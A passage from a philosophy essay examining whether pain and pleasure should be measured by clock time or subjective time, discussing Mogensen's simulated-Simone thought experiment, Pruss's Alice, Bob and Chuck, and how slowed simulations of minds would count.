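If frames and gaps are equally long, speeding up the frames can at most double the pain. For a pain to become a million times worse in this way, we would have to be unconscious for all but a millionth of our waking lives. And the pain would be worse only because it filled more *clock* time. *The Subject in Subjective Time* mentions a suggestion by Michael St. Jules that avoids this limit. If frames are instantaneous, we could count them instead of adding up their lengths, and the count could rise indefinitely. But we would again need a reason to treat each frame as a unit of pain.

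### Simone's many lives

These objections don't yet apply to simulated time, so Mogensen also considers a thought experiment in which only k varies. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Programmers later use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but all perform the same computations. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that each run produces a person with exactly Simone's experiences.

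Many people conclude that all these lives contain the same amount of pleasure and pain, and therefore that clock time can't be what counts. Mogensen agrees that if the lives are equally good in this respect, felt duration plausibly explains why. But he denies that we have good reason to think they are.

One possible reason is that nobody living these lives could tell them apart. Whether that is true depends on which moments of the lives we compare. If we compare them after the same amount of clock time, they are easy to tell apart, because after half an hour Simone is a baby in one run and middle-aged in another. If we compare them at the same point in simulated time, they are indistinguishable, but Mogensen thinks this comparison assumes that subjective time is what matters.

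We might try to stay neutral by calling two experiences indistinguishable if there is *some* way of pairing up their moments so that the subject can't tell any pair apart. Mogensen answers with an example of a mind that has almost no memory and feels an unchanging pain for one second. He compares this with the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds. The rule

f(t) = 2t

pairs each moment t of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one. After half a second of the shorter pain, for instance, the mind feels just what it feels after one second of the longer pain. The two pains are therefore indistinguishable, but the two-second pain is surely worse. So indistinguishable experiences don't always matter equally.

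The other reason is that every run performs the same computation, and computation in Turing's sense has no duration. Mogensen replies that this argument treats a known gap in such models as a discovery about minds. Experience takes place in time, so a model that leaves time out is probably incomplete. He claims only that those who think felt duration matters still have to provide a good argument, not that he has shown none exists.

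### Two identical brains at different speeds

His reply to the computational argument is weaker if we leave computation out. The same physical events could occur in two identical brains, but twice as fast in one of them. A description of the two brains can include every duration, so it doesn't leave time out. It still seems that if the slower brain has two minutes of pain, the faster one goes through the same pain in one minute.

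In a similar example from Lee, you must choose between two hour-long sessions of pain, and your brain will run twice as fast as usual in one of them. Intuitively, you should choose the session at normal speed, because the other would be like two ordinary hours of pain. Mogensen could answer that this example relies on the same intuition, and that we still have no explanation of why the pace doesn't matter.

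His own example suggests one. During a two-second pain in an ordinary brain, the neurons fire about twice as many times as during a one-second pain. The rule f(t) = 2t pairs up the moments of experience but not the physical events that produce them. If someone slows a one-second pain so that it takes two seconds, the number of events stays the same, and each event in one run matches exactly one in the other. We can therefore say that the ordinary two-second pain is worse because more happens in it, and this gives us no reason to think that the slowed pain is worse.

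The mind in Mogensen's example feels pain continuously, so there may be no separate events to count. But continuous processes also have a pace. If charge leaks from the mind's parts in ten milliseconds, an ordinary two-second pain lasts for 200 leak times and a one-second pain for 100. If the mind runs at half speed, the one-second pain takes two seconds, but the leak time also doubles to twenty milliseconds, so the pain still lasts for 100 leak times.

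Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, uses three short lives to raise the same problem. Alice feels unchanging pleasure for an hour. Bob feels the same pleasure for two hours. Chuck has the same stream of experiences as Bob, but at twice the speed, so he lives for only an hour. Pruss takes as an axiom that the same stream of experiences has the same value at any speed. Chuck's life should then be as pleasant as Bob's, and therefore better than Alice's. But if their pleasure is perfectly smooth, Chuck seems to feel exactly what Alice feels at every moment of the same hour.

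One solution is to say, as Pruss's title does, that pleasure is discrete, so Chuck has twice as many units as Alice. Another is to say that the amount of pleasure depends on the process that produces it, which runs twice as fast in Chuck. Someone who measures pleasure by clock time can instead reject the axiom and say that Alice and Chuck are equally well off.

Measuring by the clock has odd results for slow minds. Consider a headache that lasts one hour of simulated time:

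| Mind | Duration by the clock | Badness if clock time counts | Badness if simulated time counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast upload, k = 0.001 | 3.6 seconds | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| Ordinary brain, k = 1 | 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| Slow simulation, k = 1,000 | About 6 weeks | 1,000 | 1 |

If clock time determines how much an experience counts, an operator could make a happy life a thousand times better for the person living it by running it a thousand times slower. The operator could also take a computer that can run one happy person at full speed and use it to run 1,000, each a thousand times slower. In a year, each would experience less than nine hours of happiness, but together they would have 1,000 years of it by the clock, with no more computation than before. If the computer runs them in turn and the time each spends paused doesn't count, the total falls to one year.

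The intensity of a pain creates a further difficulty. Neurons signal a stronger pain partly by firing faster. In a brain slowed by a factor of 1,000, a neuron that used to fire 50 times a second fires once every 20 seconds. If we measured both intensity and duration by the clock, the pain would be roughly a thousand times weaker and last a thousand times longer. For a pain with intensity i and normal duration T, the total would be

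(i/k) × (k × T) = i × T,

just as it was before the slowdown. The philosopher Pablo Stafforini made a related suggestion in the discussion of Tomasik's post. The same program contains the same quantity of pain at any speed, he wrote, and only its density changes. To make the slowed pain a thousand times worse, one has to measure its duration by the clock but its intensity by the brain's own pace. Mogensen could defend this by saying that intensity is part of how a pain feels and its length is not, but he would have to explain why welfare should combine the two.

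These arguments support simulated time as the measure for copies of the same mind, because we can match the copies event by event. We can't use them to compare a person with a flycatcher, or with a digital mind that isn't a copy of anyone. We shouldn't count every event in a brain, because that would imply that a large brain suffers more just for having more neurons. When asked on the forum whether a brain with twice as many neurons would have twice the happiness, Tomasik answered that extra parallel processing counts only if it adds to the conscious feelings. To apply that answer to a flycatcher, we would have to know which events in its brain make up the feeling and how many of them equal one of ours. Lee suspects there is no straightforward way to measure how much experience even a human has over time.
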